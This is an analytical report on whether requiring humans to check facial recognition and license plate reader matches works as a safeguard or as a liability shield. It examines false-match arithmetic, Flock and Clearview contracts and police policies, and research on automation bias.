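# Human verification of automated face and license plate matches: safeguard or liability shield

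## How automated matching produces false matches, and what a human check is meant to do

Facial recognition software and automated license plate readers compare a photograph with stored records and report possible matches. Police use face search to identify people in images, and plate readers to find stolen cars and cars linked to wanted people. Some shops and casinos run live camera systems that compare each visitor with a list of banned faces. All of these systems produce false matches, in which the software links an image or a plate to the wrong person or vehicle. Police who act on a false match can arrest someone who was never at the scene, or stop a driver who has done nothing wrong.

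Vendors, the companies that supply the systems, commonly tell customers that a person must check a match before anyone acts on it. This check is human verification, and the officer, analyst or guard who does it is the operator. How easily an operator can catch a false match depends on its cause. If the software misread a plate, the operator can often see the error by checking the photograph. A stranger who looks like a burglar is much harder to spot, because the software searches for faces that look alike.

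### From a photograph to a list of candidates

A face search starts with a probe, the image of the unknown person. *Face Recognition*, a slide presentation from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the steps (Grother, 2026). The software finds the face in the image and aligns it. A neural network then converts the face into a template, a string of numbers that represents its features. The software compares this template with the stored template of each person in the database, called the gallery, and gives each comparison a similarity score. The owner of the system can set a threshold score below which the software reports nothing.

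A similarity score is one algorithm's measure of how alike two images are, not the probability that they show the same person. Grother reports that one vendor's algorithm gave two photographs of John Lennon, taken about five years apart, a score of 6803.72, while another vendor's gave them 0.4118. Both scores counted as strong matches. According to NIST's *Annex 17*, larger databases also tend to yield higher scores, because they contain more people who resemble the person in the search photo. An officer who reads a score of 0.95 as 95% certainty is therefore mistaken, and the screen may show nothing to correct the error.

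The owner can run the search with or without a score threshold. With a threshold, the software returns only the candidates who score above it, and sometimes returns nobody. Without one, it returns a fixed number of candidates ranked by score, however low their scores are. In Grother's illustration, the scores of eight candidates range from 3.142 down to 0.016, and a threshold of 3.0 would have removed all but the first candidate.

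Police investigations generally work from the ranked list. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, describe the threshold in such work as effectively zero, because human reviewers are assigned to examine the candidates. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), an evaluation of the face search in the UK's Police National Database, assumed up to 200 candidates per search. In practice, lists may be shorter, and more than one officer typically reviews them.

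If the culprit is not in the database, a search that returns a ranked list still puts the enrolled person whose face scores closest at the top. *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark*, published by Biometric Update, explains that every search in NIST's no-threshold test returns a candidate. Grother therefore puts the algorithm's false alarm rate at 100% for searches where the person is absent. In those searches, the operator is the only safeguard against an innocent person being identified, and the correct decision is to reject every face on the list.

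A threshold helps only if users don't lower it. Grother outlines a search on software from the vendor Clearview AI in which a threshold of 45 returns nothing. The user can then lower it to 42, which returns two leads, with scores of 43.1 and 42.8, even though the evidence hasn't changed.

### Why large databases produce lookalikes

The arithmetic of lookalikes is short. Let f be the false match rate, the chance that the software scores two different people above the threshold, and let N be the number of people in the database. One comparison avoids a false match with probability 1 − f, and a search avoids one only if all N comparisons do. So, for a culprit who is not in the database:

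**Chance of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − f)^N**

Even if the false match rate per comparison (f) is only 1 in 1 million, a search of 10 million faces (N) will return about 10 false matches on average (N × f), and the chance of at least one is above 99.99%. When N × f is far below 1, that chance is roughly N × f. Grother gives the example of a casino with a list of 500 known cheats and the same f. Each visitor has a 1 in 2,000 chance of triggering a false match, so 10,000 visitors a day would produce about five false matches.

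The formula is exact only if comparisons are independent and all have the same f, and neither condition holds exactly. Some algorithms adjust their scores so that the rate of false matches per search stays roughly constant as the database grows. The value of f also differs a great deal between groups of people. For one 2023 algorithm at a single fixed threshold, Grother reports about 1 false match in 16,000 comparisons among Polish men aged 20 to 35, and about 1 in 72 among Nigerian women over 65. The National Physical Laboratory found the same kind of gap in the UK police software. At a threshold of 0.8, searches for people who were not in the database returned a false candidate 0.04% of the time for white subjects, 5.5% for Black subjects and 9.9% for Black women. These errors put at risk the people in the database whose photographs are returned in a search for someone else.

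Raising the threshold reduces false matches. Grother and colleagues calculated that, in a gallery of 12 million, holding false matches to 1 search in 400 required a false match rate of about 1 in 5 billion per comparison, nearly 5,000 times lower than the "1 in 1 million" above. A higher threshold also misses real culprits, since a true match from a poor or old photograph may score lower than a good lookalike. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, the software with no threshold ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. A threshold of 0.9 eliminated false matches but reduced the success rate to 91.9%.

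An investigator with an unsolved robbery has good reason to prefer the first setting, because the list will then include nearly every culprit the search could find. The operator then has to remove the innocent people who are also on the list.

### What the accuracy figures measure

Face recognition vendors have achieved very low error rates in tests. NEC (2026) reported an error rate of 0.06% on a gallery of 12 million people, the best result in NIST's one-to-many test of February 2026. In August, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had ranked first in all of NIST's mugshot searches, including the one with 12 million identities, but it gave no absolute error rate. Accuracy is also high on some weaker images. Biometric Update reported in 2025 that the vendor Keyless had ranked the right person first in 99.93% of searches comparing webcam pictures with mugshots.

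These percentages count missed matches. Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score in half of latest NIST* explains that, to rank algorithms, NIST fixes the share of searches that return a false candidate at 3 in 1,000, then counts how often each algorithm misses a person who is in the gallery. A miss rate of 0.06% therefore measures how often a search fails to find a culprit who is in the database. It does not measure the risk to an innocent person, which is that the search returns them when the culprit is not in the database. At NIST's setting, 3 in 1,000 such searches return somebody. With no threshold, all of them do. The 99.93% figure comes from the no-threshold test, so it too covers only searches for people who were in the gallery.

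Grother writes that a face search will essentially always succeed if the algorithm is a recent leading one, the person is in the database, the stored photograph is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image, and the image has only limited quality problems. He lists some exceptions, including twins. A police force chooses which algorithm to buy, but it often cannot know whether the person is in the database, and whoever mounted the camera largely determined the image quality.

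Stills from surveillance cameras are often of poor quality. The person may be far away, looking down or sideways, moving, or standing in bad light, and the recorder compresses the image. The test photographs for the UK police software had about 200 pixels between the eyes. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026) simulated poor operational images by shrinking faces until the eyes were 5 or 6 pixels apart, and found that the quality of the probe image affected performance far more than the make-up of the database did.

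Poor images cause misses, but they can also increase the number of false matches. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) identifies heavy blur and very low resolution, both common in surveillance footage, as possible causes of this increase. Grother shows a 32-by-24-pixel face that scored high against a different person. He treats such images as anomalous inputs that owners should keep out of the neural network.

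Older results overstate some of these problems. In 2021 Grother and colleagues found error rates often above 20% on photographs from self-service kiosks, where faces were cropped at the edge or tilted sharply down. By 2026, Grother could enroll his own 2004 portrait in a database with 12 million other people, search with a picture of himself in shadow or in full side view, and get the portrait back as the top result with a high score. Better algorithms have solved much of the difficulty with pose and lighting, but they cannot find a culprit who is not in the database or restore detail that the camera never recorded.

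### How a plate reader produces an alert

Plate readers have an easier task, since a plate carries a few printed characters designed to be legible. A camera on a pole or patrol car photographs each passing vehicle. Software finds the plate and converts its characters to text. A computer then checks the text against a "hot list" of wanted plates, which may include those of stolen cars, missing people's cars and cars tied to a suspect. If the text is on the list, the system alerts the operator.

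A license plate alert can be wrong because of a misread, in which the software takes an 8 for a B or an O for a D and the result happens to match somebody else's listed plate. It can also be wrong because of a stale entry, a record that was once right but no longer is, such as a recovered car still listed as stolen. A stale entry can produce a false alert even when the camera and software work correctly.

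Even a small rate of misreads matters, because almost none of the cars that pass are wanted. In a hypothetical example, a city's cameras make 1,000,000 reads, 200 of them of wanted cars. The software transcribes 99% of plates correctly, and 1 in 50 misreads matches a listed plate.

- Of the 200 wanted cars, the software reads 198 correctly and sends 198 true alerts.
- Of the other 999,800 cars, it misreads about 10,000. One in 50 of those lands on the list, which gives about 200 false alerts.

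A system that is right about 99% of plates can be wrong in about half of its alerts. In this example, an operator then looks at each alert and accepts 98% of the true ones.

| Share of false alerts the operator catches | True alerts accepted | False alerts accepted | Share of accepted alerts that are false |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 194 | 20 | about 9% |
| 50% | 194 | 100 | about 34% |

In general, let R be the number of reads, W the number of wanted cars among them, a the share of plates read correctly, and c the share of misreads that land on a listed plate. True alerts are T = W × a, and false alerts are F = (R − W) × (1 − a) × c. If the operator accepts a share s of true alerts and catches a share d of false ones, then:

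**False share of accepted alerts = F(1 − d) / [F(1 − d) + T × s]**

The share of accepted alerts that are false depends on more than the operator's vigilance, d. If the same city buys software that reads 99.9% of plates correctly, false alerts fall to about 20. Even an operator who catches only half of them ends up with about 5% false among the accepted alerts, compared with 9% for the careful operator using the worse software. That 9% rises to about 17% if there are 100 wanted cars instead of 200, with the same cameras and operator. These figures are invented to show the mechanism, and audits are needed to measure how often real alerts are false.

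The same formula applies to face search, where F is the number of searches that return an innocent person. Without a threshold, F includes every search for someone who is not in the database. Police seldom know that number in advance, so an officer cannot judge from a low miss rate alone how much to trust the top-ranked face.

### Looking again, and looking elsewhere

Human verification covers two activities, and which one is done matters more than the fact that a human does it. Visual comparison means checking whether the two faces, or the plate and its transcription, agree. Corroboration means finding evidence that does not come from the match, such as an alibi, a phone's location record or a fresh check of the stolen-car database. Grother's diagram of the process includes both, since the reviewer compares photographs and also uses information about the case. He notes that the human reviewer's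 false alarm rate is above zero, and lists training, fatigue and the time allowed among the influences on the review.

Visual comparison works well for catching misread plates. The operator looks at the photograph, sees a B where the software recorded an 8, and dismisses the alert. But visual comparison cannot catch a stale entry on the list. Suppose that 20 of the 200 listed cars in the example were already back with their owners. An operator who caught every misread would still accept about 19 alerts for those cars, because the plate in the photograph matches the one on the list. To find the mistake, the operator would have to check the record's current status.

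Face recognition software searches perhaps millions of people for those who most resemble the probe, so spotting a false match is far harder for the operator than telling apart two strangers chosen at random. The operator also knows that the software proposed the match, which can lead to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer instead of looking for evidence oneself. A second look at the same two pictures may therefore add little.

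Some steps that look like corroboration are closer to another visual comparison. After a face search, police may put the candidate's photograph in a lineup and show it to a witness. In *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026) tested lineups in which the "suspect" was an innocent lookalike drawn from galleries of 500, 5,000 and 24,000 images. Larger galleries made witnesses more likely to pick the wrong person, and more confident when they did. Although the witness is not the operator, the resemblance that misled the software can mislead the witness too, whereas a record placing the candidate in another city at the time of the crime does not depend on resemblance. Argueta and colleagues question whether this kind of lineup should be enough on its own to justify an arrest.

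### Two readings of the requirement

On one view, the human check is a working safeguard, in which software narrows millions of possibilities to a few and a trained person with access to the facts of the case removes the errors. A serious argument for holding that person responsible is that an officer can check an alibi or call the car's owner, which the vendor usually cannot do. The officer also has the legal power to arrest, and would have less reason to investigate if a rule let officers blame the software.

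On the other reading, the requirement mainly serves as a liability shield, which keeps responsibility for errors away from the party that benefits from the system. The operator becomes what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. The operator is held responsible for a false match even though the vendor designed the algorithm and the agency chose the threshold, the length of the candidate list and the time allowed for review.

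If the human check is a safeguard, we would expect operators to reject most false matches under working conditions, and failures to come mainly from people who skipped steps they had the means to take. If it mainly shifts blame, we would expect operators to let many false matches through even when they follow instructions, and those instructions to call for visual comparison where only corroboration could expose the error. Spending is also evidence, because a safeguard needs training, time and records of how often operators reject matches. An organisation that relies on the check but never measures it has little basis for saying that it works. Contracts and court rulings show whether the people held liable for errors could have prevented them.

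A rule requiring human verification can be both a safeguard and a liability shield, since a check that catches nine false matches in ten may still put all the blame for the tenth on the operator. Wrongful arrests alone can't show how well the check works, because a false match that an operator catches leads to no arrest or lawsuit, and usually no news story. A fair test needs the catch rate, d in the formula, as well as accounts of what happened when the check failed.

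## What vendor contracts and police policies require of the operator

An operator's duty to check a match comes from the vendor's contract and policies and from the police department's rules. Their wording determines whether the operator must make a visual comparison or corroborate the match with other evidence. The contract also allocates the cost of an undetected false match between the vendor and the customer.

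### The instruction to check

Flock Safety, an Atlanta company, sells license plate readers to police, businesses and residential communities. Its *License Plate Reader Policy* (last updated November 2025) covers the duty to check in one sentence, under which users "should confirm the computer translation" before they act on an alert or a search. The translation is the text that the software produced from the photograph of the plate, so users confirm it by comparing it with the photograph.

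Confirming the characters on the plate will catch many misreads but no stale entries. The policy also defines an alert broadly enough to include a match on a vehicle's characteristics, such as its color or make. This check does little to test such a match, and the policy contains no separate instruction for it.

Clearview AI, whose software searches faces collected from the public internet, demands more. Its *Code of Conduct* describes search results as "indicative and not definitive" and requires users to do further research and investigation to verify any result. The *Clearview FAQ* gives much the same answer on whether officers may treat a result as a positive identification or use it in court, with the word "must" in capitals. An older user agreement required users to "independently support and verify" all search results.

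That is closer to corroboration, which suits face search better than a second look does. But Clearview doesn't specify what the research must include. A detective could do further research by following the web link that comes with a result and finding the candidate's name, home town and twenty more photographs, none of which shows that the candidate is the person in the surveillance still.

### What a clause about checking can do

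A clause requiring operators to check matches can serve as a safety instruction, a limit on permitted use, a disclaimer of accuracy or a transfer of cost. One way to tell these apart is by what happens when an operator skips the check. If the clause is only a safety instruction, nothing changes between vendor and customer. If it limits permitted use, the customer has broken a condition and the vendor may be able to cut off access. If it disclaims accuracy, a customer who accepted it will struggle to argue in a later dispute that the vendor promised correct results. If it transfers cost, it determines which of them bears the loss, and can apply whether or not anyone checked the match.

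In its code of conduct, Clearview instructs users to verify results and warns that it cannot guarantee their accuracy. It makes access conditional on compliance with the code. This condition appears in its 2024 terms (Clearview AI, 2024) and again in the terms of March 2026, which are included in the City of North Port's *Notice of Intent to Award a Sole/Single Source Procurement* (2026), the papers for a Florida police department's subscription renewal. The North Port order form makes a police commander the administrator, responsible for overseeing the department's users.

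A condition like this could be a real safeguard, but Clearview would first have to learn that a detective had skipped the research. The detective's own department is much better placed to find that out.

Flock covers the same points in separate documents, with the instruction to check matches in its policy and the disclaimer and cost rules in its contract.

### Inside a Flock contract

The police department of Bellevue, Kentucky, has a two-year agreement with Flock Safety, signed on December 18, 2025, that costs $21,600 a year. Flock provides the service "as is" and does not warrant the results of using it or that it will be free of errors, but promises reasonable efforts to minimize errors and interruptions. If equipment or its built-in software is defective, the city's only remedy is for Flock to try to repair or replace it.

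The liability clause limits Flock's liability in two ways. It excludes liability for several kinds of loss, including any that comes from "incomplete, corrupt, or inaccurate data", under every legal theory, including negligence and product liability. It also caps Flock's total liability for all other losses at the fees for the previous 12 months. Neither limit applies to gross negligence, willful misconduct or Flock's indemnities.

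An indemnity is a promise to cover somebody else's losses. Flock's indemnity covers claims over copyrighted material, inventions and devices used under the agreement, wording aimed at intellectual property disputes. It also covers injury or damage that Flock causes while installing its equipment. Even this coverage is capped at 12 months' fees.

To see how the clauses work together, suppose a Bellevue camera misreads a plate, an officer stops an innocent driver at gunpoint, and the city pays $200,000 (an invented figure) to settle the claim. The city then asks Flock to contribute.

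- The indemnity does not help, since a wrongful stop is neither an intellectual property claim nor an installation accident.
- A claim for breach of warranty runs into the "as is" clause.
- A claim for ordinary negligence runs into the exclusion for inaccurate data.
- If the city somehow got past that exclusion, the cap would limit it to $21,600, leaving it to bear at least $178,400.

The city could recover more only by proving gross negligence or willful misconduct. The driver signed no contract, so the cap does not settle what the driver could claim from Flock directly. The limits also apply only as far as state law allows, and a court may or may not uphold them.

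Another clause makes each side liable for the wrongs of its own employees. The city is also responsible for everything its users do or fail to do, including an officer's failure to check the photograph. Flock is in principle responsible for a badly built plate reader, but the exclusion and the cap remove most of what the city could recover for it.

Flock Safety's *Master Services Agreement* with Collin County, Texas, from November 2025, has nearly the same disclaimer, cap and indemnity as Bellevue's, but it doesn't require the county to verify alerts. Its "entire agreement" clause lists the documents that make up the contract, including the fee schedule for reinstalling cameras but not the License Plate Reader Policy. The instruction to confirm the plate is therefore advice from outside the contract, and a deputy who ignores it doesn't breach any specific term.

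This counts against a simple version of the liability shield hypothesis. Flock's protection against its own customers comes from ordinary commercial terms, which move the cost of a false alert onto the customer and would work just as well if Flock had never told anyone to check alerts. The instruction may still help Flock in other ways, for instance by letting it argue that an officer's failure to check was the real cause of a wrongful stop.

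### Who answers for the hot list

Stale hot list entries are a different problem because usually neither the vendor nor the officer made the entry. In an agreement with the town of Lysander, New York, Flock Safety (2025) offers automatic alerts from the FBI's National Crime Information Center and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, along with unlimited custom hot lists to which customers can add a suspect's plate.

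Flock Safety's *Master Services Agreement* (2024), which went before the council of Los Gatos, California, defines a "Hotlist" as a file of plates of interest, made up of national data, alerts for missing people and plates entered by hand. The main terms do not require either party to keep those entries current.

In Los Angeles, how long an entry stays on a hot list depends on who made it. The Los Angeles Police Commission's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026), by the commission's inspector general, describes three sources of hot list data for automatic license plate readers (ALPRs). An entry in the California Department of Justice's database stays there until the agency that made it removes it. Entries that the Los Angeles police make by hand expire after three days, but the county sheriff's entries do not expire automatically.

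Neither Flock nor the officer on the street controls these records. If another agency forgot to remove a recovered car from the state database, checking the database again returns the same error, and the officer would have to reach that agency or the car's owner to learn that the car was recovered. A three-day expiration removes many such errors before an officer sees them, but it also drops cars that are still missing unless someone enters them again.

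### How far the terms vary

Customers can get better terms than Bellevue's. The table compares the two agreements from 2025 with the unsigned Los Gatos version from 2024.

| Term | Bellevue and Collin County | Los Gatos |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to verify an alert | None in the contract | None in the main terms |
| Accuracy warranty | None | None, but the disclaimer of errors does not cover Flock's own negligence or willful misconduct |
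| Liability cap | 12 months' fees ($21,600 in Bellevue) | Twice 12 months' fees ($102,000) |
| Exceptions to the cap | Gross negligence, willful misconduct, indemnities | The same, plus warranties and intellectual property infringement |
| What Flock indemnifies | Intellectual property claims and installation damage, up to 12 months' fees | Intellectual property claims, and losses from Flock's negligence, recklessness or willful misconduct |
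| What the customer indemnifies | Nothing | Nothing |

The most important difference is the indemnity. If a careless software update by Flock led to a wrongful stop in Los Gatos, the town could ask Flock to cover the loss, and the cap would not apply. Everett, Washington, got a smaller concession. Its agreement keeps the usual cap of a year's fees, but the cap protects both parties (Flock Safety, 2024).

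Los Angeles got worse terms in January 2025, when its police department signed an agreement to borrow 50 Flock cameras for free for the Pacific Palisades area after the wildfire there. According to the Los Angeles Police Commission's inspector general, the agreement makes the city and its users responsible for all acts and omissions and has no provision for data breaches or other liability caused by Flock. The space for the city attorney's approval is unsigned. Free equipment also weakens a customer's usual protection, because a cap on the vendor's liability equal to a year's fees is zero when there are no fees.

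The bigger gap the inspector general found is that the Los Angeles police have no written agreement with Axon or Flock on how to secure plate data from about 1,500 patrol cars. Axon makes the cars' cameras, and police search the data through Flock's application. The department does have contracts with Axon and with Motorola Solutions, which supplies its roof-mounted readers and some of the pole cameras. The review mainly discusses who owns the data under those contracts, who may see it and how long it is kept. Its recommended terms for all future contracts cover data security, privacy, access, retention and auditing, but not accuracy or responsibility for a false alert.

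Some customers do not have a fixed contract. Flock Safety's March 2025 order form with Monroe, Washington, binds the city to terms posted on the company's website, and Flock has rewritten its standard terms several times since. In *The Deal has been Altered Further*, Van Pelt (2026) compared the February 16, 2026, terms clause by clause with the December version. Van Pelt is a critic of Flock and not a lawyer, but quotes the old and new text. The February terms keep the liability cap of 12 months' fees but delete the exception for gross negligence and willful misconduct. They also drop both sides' indemnities and send disputes to mediation, then binding arbitration under Georgia law. Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), also concluded that the new terms widen Flock's protection in cases of gross negligence or willful misconduct.

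Flock replied the next day in *Flock Provides Terms & Conditions Update to Make Definitions Simpler* (2026). The company said the update was for clarity and consistency and did not change "core rights or obligations". It added that it was open to accommodating customers whose own laws restrict the choice of governing law. The reply covers data ownership, disclosure and arbitration, but not the deleted exception. On that point the company's description is hard to accept, because a city that proved gross negligence could recover more than a year's fees under the December terms but not under the February terms.

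Flock revised the terms again in August 2026. Its chief legal officer describes the main changes in *Building on Trust* (Haley, 2026). Flock added security commitments and a statement that it does not sell customers' data, and it removed a February restriction on customers' right to leave when they lose their funding. Customers must now represent that they have the rights and permissions to supply their data, and that they will obtain any notices, signs or consents the law requires. Flock may now suspend a customer it reasonably suspects of misuse, whereas it previously had to establish a violation.

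None of the changes Haley lists concerns the liability cap, the indemnities or the accuracy of matches, but one could matter after a false alert. The August terms forbid customers from using the service to violate another person's legal rights. A wrongful stop may violate those rights, so a city could be in breach of contract as well as facing a lawsuit. Haley presents the rule as a ban on harassment and stalking, and applying it to an honest mistake would be a stretch, but the wording permits that reading. The terms do not affect customers such as Bellevue that signed a separate agreement.

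### The accuracy claims beside the disclaimers

Flock Safety's instruction to confirm the plate comes at the end of a paragraph in which the company claims "a high rate of accuracy", calls errors infrequent and explains that it withholds low-confidence reads. Flock can consistently make these claims and decline to guarantee every read. But it doesn't say what the accuracy rate is, so a police chief can't work out from the policy how much checking the alerts will need. Even 99% accuracy on plates can leave half of the alerts false.

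In a notarized statement in the City of North Port papers, Clearview's chief legal officer writes that the algorithm has consistently achieved "greater than 99% accuracy across all demographics" in NIST's tests. A footnote limits the demographic results to one-to-one comparisons, in which the software decides whether two images show the same person. The results for database searches come from the "investigative" setting in tests from June 2024. That setting has no threshold, so those results cover only searches for people who are in the database.

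Gallery size also affects the number of false matches. Clearview advertises more than 50 billion images. Even at the false match rate of 1 in 5 billion that Grother and colleagues calculated for a gallery of 12 million, searching Clearview's images for someone who isn't in them would produce about 10 false matches on average. This is only a rough indication, because many of the images show the same people and Clearview can set its threshold differently.

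A Clearview AI brochure also promises "high quality investigative leads in seconds" and claims that rapid identifications lead to early apprehensions and lower crime. A chief deciding whether to buy the software reads these claims, while a detective using it reads that results are not definitive. Both statements can be true, since a lead that arrives in seconds may take days to verify. But a department that budgets only for the search will be short of staff to verify the leads.

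### "Investigative lead only"

Police departments in the United States commonly add their own rule that a face match is only an investigative lead. In its usual form, the rule lets officers use a match to decide whom to investigate but does not let them arrest anyone on the match alone. This is a sensible response to the lookalike problem, and it goes beyond what Flock requires for plates, because an officer who has only compared two photographs still has just a lead.

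The rule's weakness is that it bars arrests based on a software match alone without defining what evidence would be enough. A detective investigating a store robbery could ask a colleague to compare the two faces, and the colleague might agree that they match. The detective could then put the candidate's photograph in a lineup, and the store clerk might pick it out. The rule would no longer prevent an arrest, even though all of the evidence rests on the same resemblance. Resemblance of this kind also misled witnesses in the lineups that Argueta and colleagues tested. A rule requiring evidence independent of the suspect's appearance would prevent this arrest, or at least delay it until someone checked an alibi.

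A bare rule of this kind also doesn't specify who does the checking. It could be the analyst who ran the search, the detective who wants to close the case, or a second reviewer who hasn't seen the first one's answer. The rule also leaves open how long the review should take and whether the reviewer should see the similarity score, so two departments could adopt the same wording and run very different checks. And without a required record of rejected candidates, a department can't calculate its catch rate.

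Under the Los Angeles rule for plate readers, officers "shall attempt to verify" the records before they make an investigative stop, according to the Los Angeles Police Commission's inspector general. The rule is clearer than the lead-only rule about when the check must happen, and it covers more than Flock's instruction because it applies to the record behind the alert as well as the plate. But an officer who tries to check and gets no answer has still made the required attempt. The alert does not immediately show why a plate is on the list, so the officer has to look up the reason on the patrol car's computer, sometimes while following the vehicle. Even a completed check can fail if the record is out of date, which may explain some of the 161 alerts in two months in which officers confirmed the plate but the car turned out not to be stolen.

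The department also requires little training and keeps limited records. Staff who want access to the plate database must take a two-hour online course and pass a quiz, but the department does not require them to recertify. The Axon application lets an officer choose one outcome for each alert from a list, and it records "no action taken" if the officer chooses nothing. It does not include outcomes of alerts from the roof-mounted readers. The inspector general could not reliably determine from this data how officers had responded to alerts, and recommended a standard way of documenting the resulting stops. Until the department has one, it cannot tell how often the required attempt at verification prevents a bad stop.

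### The vendors' case

Vendors have good reasons to make the customer responsible for checking matches. Officers can check an alibi or a car's status, and they decide whether to stop a car, draw a weapon or apply for a warrant. Vendors have no authority over these decisions. A vendor that knows its product makes mistakes would also deserve criticism if it did not warn users.

The vendors also offer some practical help alongside their warnings. Flock withholds low-confidence reads, offers training, and encourages customers to adopt a use policy and audit searches regularly. Clearview supplies auditing tools and links to the pages where photographs appeared. There is also a commercial argument for the liability caps. Bellevue pays $21,600 a year, and one wrongful stop could cost many times that. If Flock had to insure every decision an officer made after an alert, it would have to charge much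 more or leave the market.

This argument is strongest for mistakes that only the police can discover, such as a match to someone with an alibi nobody asked about, and much weaker for errors that the vendor can reduce. Flock sets how confident its software must be before an alert goes out, and Clearview sets the default threshold for new customers. An officer can catch some of the resulting false matches but cannot make the software produce fewer. The Bellevue agreement's exclusion for inaccurate data covers errors caused by a vendor's ordinary carelessness as well as unavoidable ones.

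The Los Gatos agreement suggests that a vendor can cover losses from its own negligence without insuring every police decision, and still stay in business. Flock agreed to do so in return for $51,000 a year. The indemnity does not apply to the extent that the town's "sole or active negligence" caused the loss. If a misread led to a wrongful stop, Flock could argue that the officer never looked at the photograph, and who pays for the stop might then depend on whether the town could show that somebody had checked.

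## Why people defer to an automated answer

Requiring officers to check every match helps only if it changes what they do. Psychologists began testing this kind of requirement in the 1990s, after airlines had computers do much of the monitoring in the cockpit. They studied automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, and divided the mistakes it causes into two types.

In an omission error, a person misses something because the machine did not flag it. For example, an officer who relies on a plate reader may drive past a stolen car whose plate the camera failed to read. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong flag without checking the other evidence, or despite it. An officer makes this error by stopping a car when the photograph plainly shows a different plate from the one in the alert. Verification rules target commission errors, since nobody can verify a match that the software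 never reported.

### The flight experiments

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who did a simulated flight task with a computer monitoring the instruments to people who did it without one. According to *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while they monitored four gauges and a map. They pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the plane passed a marker. Half of them also had an automated aid that signaled when to respond. The experimenters warned this group that the aid made mistakes but the gauges and map were always accurate.

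Each student faced 100 events. The aid gave the right prompt for 88 of them, no prompt for six and a wrong prompt for six.

| What the aid did | Events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gave the right prompt | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Gave no prompt | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong prompt | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 (by subtraction) |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

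Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong prompts, even though the correct reading was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

The aid still raised the total score. Students who had it gave about 11 more correct responses where it was right and about 6 fewer where it failed. In the NASA figures, people without the aid outperformed those who had it only on the 12 events where it failed, although the summary of the 1999 paper states this without that limit. If the aid had failed more often and the students had behaved the same way, its advantage would have disappeared at about 20 failures in 100. A plate reader that is wrong in half its alerts is well past that point, although officers who saw so many false alerts would probably trust it less.

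Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research on automation bias in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They concluded that it affects both experts and novices, in teams as well as individually, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. Their main explanation is that people with several tasks tend to shift their attention away from whatever the machine seems to be handling.

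### What makes people stop looking

The simplest reason is that deferring saves effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work.

One test in Skitka's report helps to distinguish laziness about checking from a real preference for the computer. Seventy students imagined that a plane's computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. The experimenters told them how reliable each source was and asked which engine to shut down. The students generally followed the more reliable source and on average showed no preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people who make commission errors have usually failed to look at the other evidence, rather than looked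 at it and dismissed it. This is fairly encouraging for plate readers, since a screen can show the photograph next to the transcription and let people check it with almost no effort. Checking an alibi takes phone calls, so people are most tempted to save effort on the kind of check that can expose a lookalike.

A long run of correct answers also discourages checking. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), found that people made more of these errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Part of the reason may be that checking such an aid so rarely turns up a mistake. If 1 alert in 100 is false and each check takes two minutes, an operator does more than three hours of checking for every false alert. If better software cuts false alerts to 1 in 1,000, that rises to more than 33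 hours.

However, people can defer to a machine without thinking highly of it. The students in the flight experiment guessed that the aid's prompts were right about 82% of the time (the true figure was 94%), yet they still followed most of the wrong ones. Students who gave lower estimates did make fewer errors of both kinds.

Anchoring, the influence of the first answer a person sees on their later judgment, is harder to separate from the other reasons people defer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists working with AI, describes one way to isolate automation bias, which is to count the cases in which someone first judges correctly and then switches to wrong advice. This requires people to commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Detectives who open a candidate list have no chance to do this because they see the ranking first.

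In experiments, time pressure has not consistently made people rely more on automation, although in theory it uses up attention that would otherwise go to checking. *Stuck on Suggestions* reports that people who were short of time relied on automation more in some experiments and less in others. Longer reviews may therefore help less than expected, at least if operators use the extra time to look at the same two photographs.

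The last cause is the belief that somebody else has checked or will check. In the flight experiment, students who said that the aid let them off-load responsibility followed more wrong prompts. The correlation was 0.66, the highest for any attitude the researchers measured, but they asked the students afterwards, so some may have been explaining their own mistakes. In a police investigation, the officer may assume that the software has filtered out the poor matches, the analyst may assume that the detective will investigate, and the detective may treat the analyst's report as the investigation.

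### Does responsibility make people check?

*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) used another flight simulation to test whether giving responsibility back to the operator reduces errors, and found that it did. According to *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), people whom the researchers had made responsible for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, verified the aid's recommendations more and showed less automation bias. This is the best experimental argument for holding the operator responsible for a false match. It suggests that a rule allowing officers to blame the software, besides being unfair to the people arrested, would let more false matches go uncaught.

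A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets by sight in a simulated combat task. Those with an aid that was right 60% of the time made more mistakes than those with an aid that was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among students whom the experimenters held accountable.

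Holding people accountable does not always reduce their deference to automation. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put professional pilots through simulated flights and held some of them accountable for their performance, which made no significant difference. Pilots in either group who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. A sense of responsibility may make pilots careful, or careful pilots may just be more likely to feel responsible.

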